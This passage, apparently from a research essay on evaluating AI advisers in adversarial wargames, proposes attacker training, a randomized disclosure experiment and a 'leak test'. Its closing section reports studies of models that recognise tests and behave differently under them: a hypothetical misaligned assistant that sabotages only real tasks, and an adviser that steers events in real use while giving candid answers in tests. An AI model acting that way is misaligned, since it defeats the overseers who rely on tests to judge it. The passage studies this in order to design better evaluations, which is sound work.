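|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The published odds | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
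| A copy of the model | 1 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Tonight's posting | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that the copy predicts the posting correctly 70% of the time. A developer who reported only the second row would miss the difference between the two ways of drawing the posting. The bottom row reverses the ranking, and a principal who expects frequent leaks should give it the most weight.

Outside zero-sum games, the developer should train two attackers at each level, one to maximize its own payoff and one to hurt the principal, because an opponent who pursues its own interests may help the principal. If the adviser recommends conceding on 51% of days, the first attacker will settle and the principal will earn 2.49, while the second will dig in and the principal will earn 0.49. The developer should report both figures, since the principal may know which kind of opponent is more likely.

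People can also attack the adviser, with the same access and a payment for each success. They may find methods that the simulation doesn't allow, such as planting a false document. The report should state how much time and computing power each attacker had, since a weak attack can make any adviser look safe. The developer needs a new attacker after each repair, because the defended versions of KataGo resisted old attacks but lost to new ones.

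### A disclosure experiment

A trained attacker shows how much an adversary could gain, but real opponents may react differently. The existing human experiments did not compare unadvised opponents who knew about an adviser with those who did not. A wargame with four groups, or arms, could make that comparison:

| Arm | What the opposing team receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | No information about an adviser |
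| 2 | A statement that an AI advises the other side |
| 3 | That statement, and the chance to query the same model |
| 4 | That statement, and each recommendation as the adviser issues it |

Organizers would assign teams to the four arms at random. Every arm would use the adviser, because otherwise a difference between the first two arms might come from the quality of the advice rather than from knowledge of the AI. The principal's team should not know which arm it is in, because a team that suspects a leak may override more of the advice. In arm 3, the opposing team should not get the principal's private data, because a real enemy would rarely have it.

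Half the games in each arm could use an adviser that models the adversary's reaction, and the other half could use an otherwise similar adviser that does not. This would show whether modelling the reaction helps, and how much the adversary has to know for it to help. The organizers should record the principal's losses as well as the number of attacks, since attacks can become rarer but more damaging.

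Such an experiment needs many games. Suppose the opposing team attacks in 50% of games in the first arm, and organizers want to detect a fall to 35% in another. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of games per arm is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 167.

Four arms would take 668 games. If organizers compare each other arm with the first and correct for three comparisons, they need about 223 games per arm, or 892 in all. Detecting a smaller fall, from 50% to 45%, would take more than 1,500 games per arm even without the correction.

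These games also have to be independent. A team that plays ten rounds tends to repeat itself, so its rounds provide less information than single games played by ten different teams. If the correlation between a team's rounds is 0.5, ten rounds provide only as much information as about 1.8 independent games, and each arm still needs about 92 teams even with ten rounds per team. Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan exercise had 48 teams. An experiment with 12 teams per arm, each playing one game, would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 50% to around 5%.

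### Checking simulated opponents against people

Simulated opponents can play thousands of games cheaply, so developers could use them to explore many scenarios and save human games for checking the results. They should check whether the simulation reproduces the *change* between arms. Suppose people attack in 50% of games when they know nothing and in 35% when they see the recommendations:

| Opponent | Attack rate, no information | Attack rate, sees recommendations |
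|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 35% |
| Simulator X | 60% | 45% |
| Simulator Y | 50% | 50% |

Simulator Y matches people's behavior perfectly in the first arm, but an adviser trained on it would learn that leaks don't matter. Simulator X attacks too often but gets the effect of disclosure right. A developer who validated both on ordinary past games would choose Y.

With 167 human games per arm, the measured fall of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to reject Y, but not to confirm small details of X. The developer should also adjust the simulator on one set of scenarios and test it on others, much as Manning and Horton tested their simulated players on new games.

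A reasonably good simulator can reduce the number of human games needed. Before each game, it predicts what that team will do, and the analysis adjusts the team's result for the prediction. If predictions and results have a correlation of 0.6 within each arm, the test needs about 107 games per arm instead of 167. Poor predictions reduce the number of games only slightly, but they don't distort the comparison much, because the estimate still comes from games played by people.

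### Testing whether the adviser understands its own effect

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) already tests opponent modelling. It draws its questions from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles, and 420 of the questions concern the opponent. Some show part of a player's behavior and ask whether the player seeks or avoids risk, or prefers quick or distant rewards. Others state those preferences and ask which action the player is most likely to take next.

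| Participants | Score on opponent questions |
|---|---|
| Professional players | 85.7 |
| Elite players | 85.5 |
| General players | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.9 |

The models were worst at predicting opponents' actions when told the opponents' attitude to risk. DeepSeek R1 scored 31.1 for risk-seeking opponents and 21.9 for cautious ones. These models are now well out of date, so the gap between them and people is weak evidence about current advisers.

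The questions also leave out the adviser's influence. They come from finished games, and no question type covers what the opponent would do after learning of a recommendation. A model could answer all 420 correctly and still give advice as if the opponent could not learn of it.

A *leak test* would fill this gap by asking the adviser to forecast the adversary's move twice, once after telling it that the advice will stay secret and once after telling it that the advice will leak. In the two-gate game, suppose the guard follows the three-quarters mixture, and the attacker tosses a coin unless it learns something that makes one gate the better target. The correct answers are then known:

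| What the adviser is told | Chance of an attack on the main gate |
|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 50% |
| The odds leak | 50%, since both gates are equally good targets against this mixture |
| Tonight's posting leaks, and the guard is at the main gate | 0% |
| Tonight's posting leaks, and the guard is at the side gate | 100% |

The second row is important because without it, an adviser that changes its forecast whenever the word "leak" appears would pass the test. The test should also check the recommendation. An adviser that expects every posting to leak should stop randomizing and keep the guard at the main gate. If it forecasts the attacks correctly but still recommends randomizing, it has modeled its influence on the attacker but hasn't used that to choose its recommendation.

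In more realistic scenarios, where algebra can't supply the answers, the disclosure experiment can. If seeing the recommendations reduces people's attack rate from 50% to 35%, the adviser should lower its forecast by a similar amount when told about the leak. An adviser that forecasts 45% in both cases has a smaller average error than one that forecasts 65% without the leak and 50% with it, but only the second predicts the 15-point drop.

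In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had twenty language models judge all 32 combinations of five facts about a possible war, ten times each, with and without one extra sentence. Developers could adapt this design by using the extra sentence to announce a leak and measuring how much the leak changed an adviser's forecasts and which other facts then affected those forecasts more or less.

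### Advisers that recognize a test

Chupilkin added a sentence to tell the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Their average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties were the most important for 12.

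An adviser that recommends milder actions because it recognizes a wargame as a test could distort the disclosure experiment. The opposing team would be reacting to milder advice than a real adversary would face.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a game between the evaluator and the AI. In its example, an AI coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a misaligned one sabotages 1% of its tasks at random. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned AI that can tell tests from real use can behave well in every test and sabotage only real tasks, so passing provides no evidence of alignment and the odds stay even. An adviser could similarly give candid forecasts in tests but steer events in real use. It could do this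 without intending to, if training had rewarded each behavior in a different setting.

Current models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate how test-like records of tests and of real use seemed. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

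Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they believed they were being observed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

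That may explain why Chupilkin's sentence had such a large effect, since it named alignment as the subject of the test. The effect also varies between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat, in a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1.

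Developers' reports leave the size of the problem unclear. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

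The adviser is especially likely to recognize the leak test as a test, because a prompt that announces a leak also reveals what is being measured. A developer should therefore run it in two forms. In the first, the developer tells the adviser directly that the enemy will read its recommendation, to see whether it can allow for its influence. In the second, the developer includes the same fact in a long briefing, perhaps as a report that the enemy has captured a radio, to see whether the adviser allows for its influence unprompted. Li and colleagues' software could estimate how recognizable each version is as a test.

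Even a well-disguised wargame may look artificial to a capable model, so the developer should also compare the adviser's recommendations in the games with those it gives in similar situations in real use. If its recommendations in real use are consistently more aggressive, the games will have measured the opposing team's reaction to a different policy from the one the adviser actually follows.
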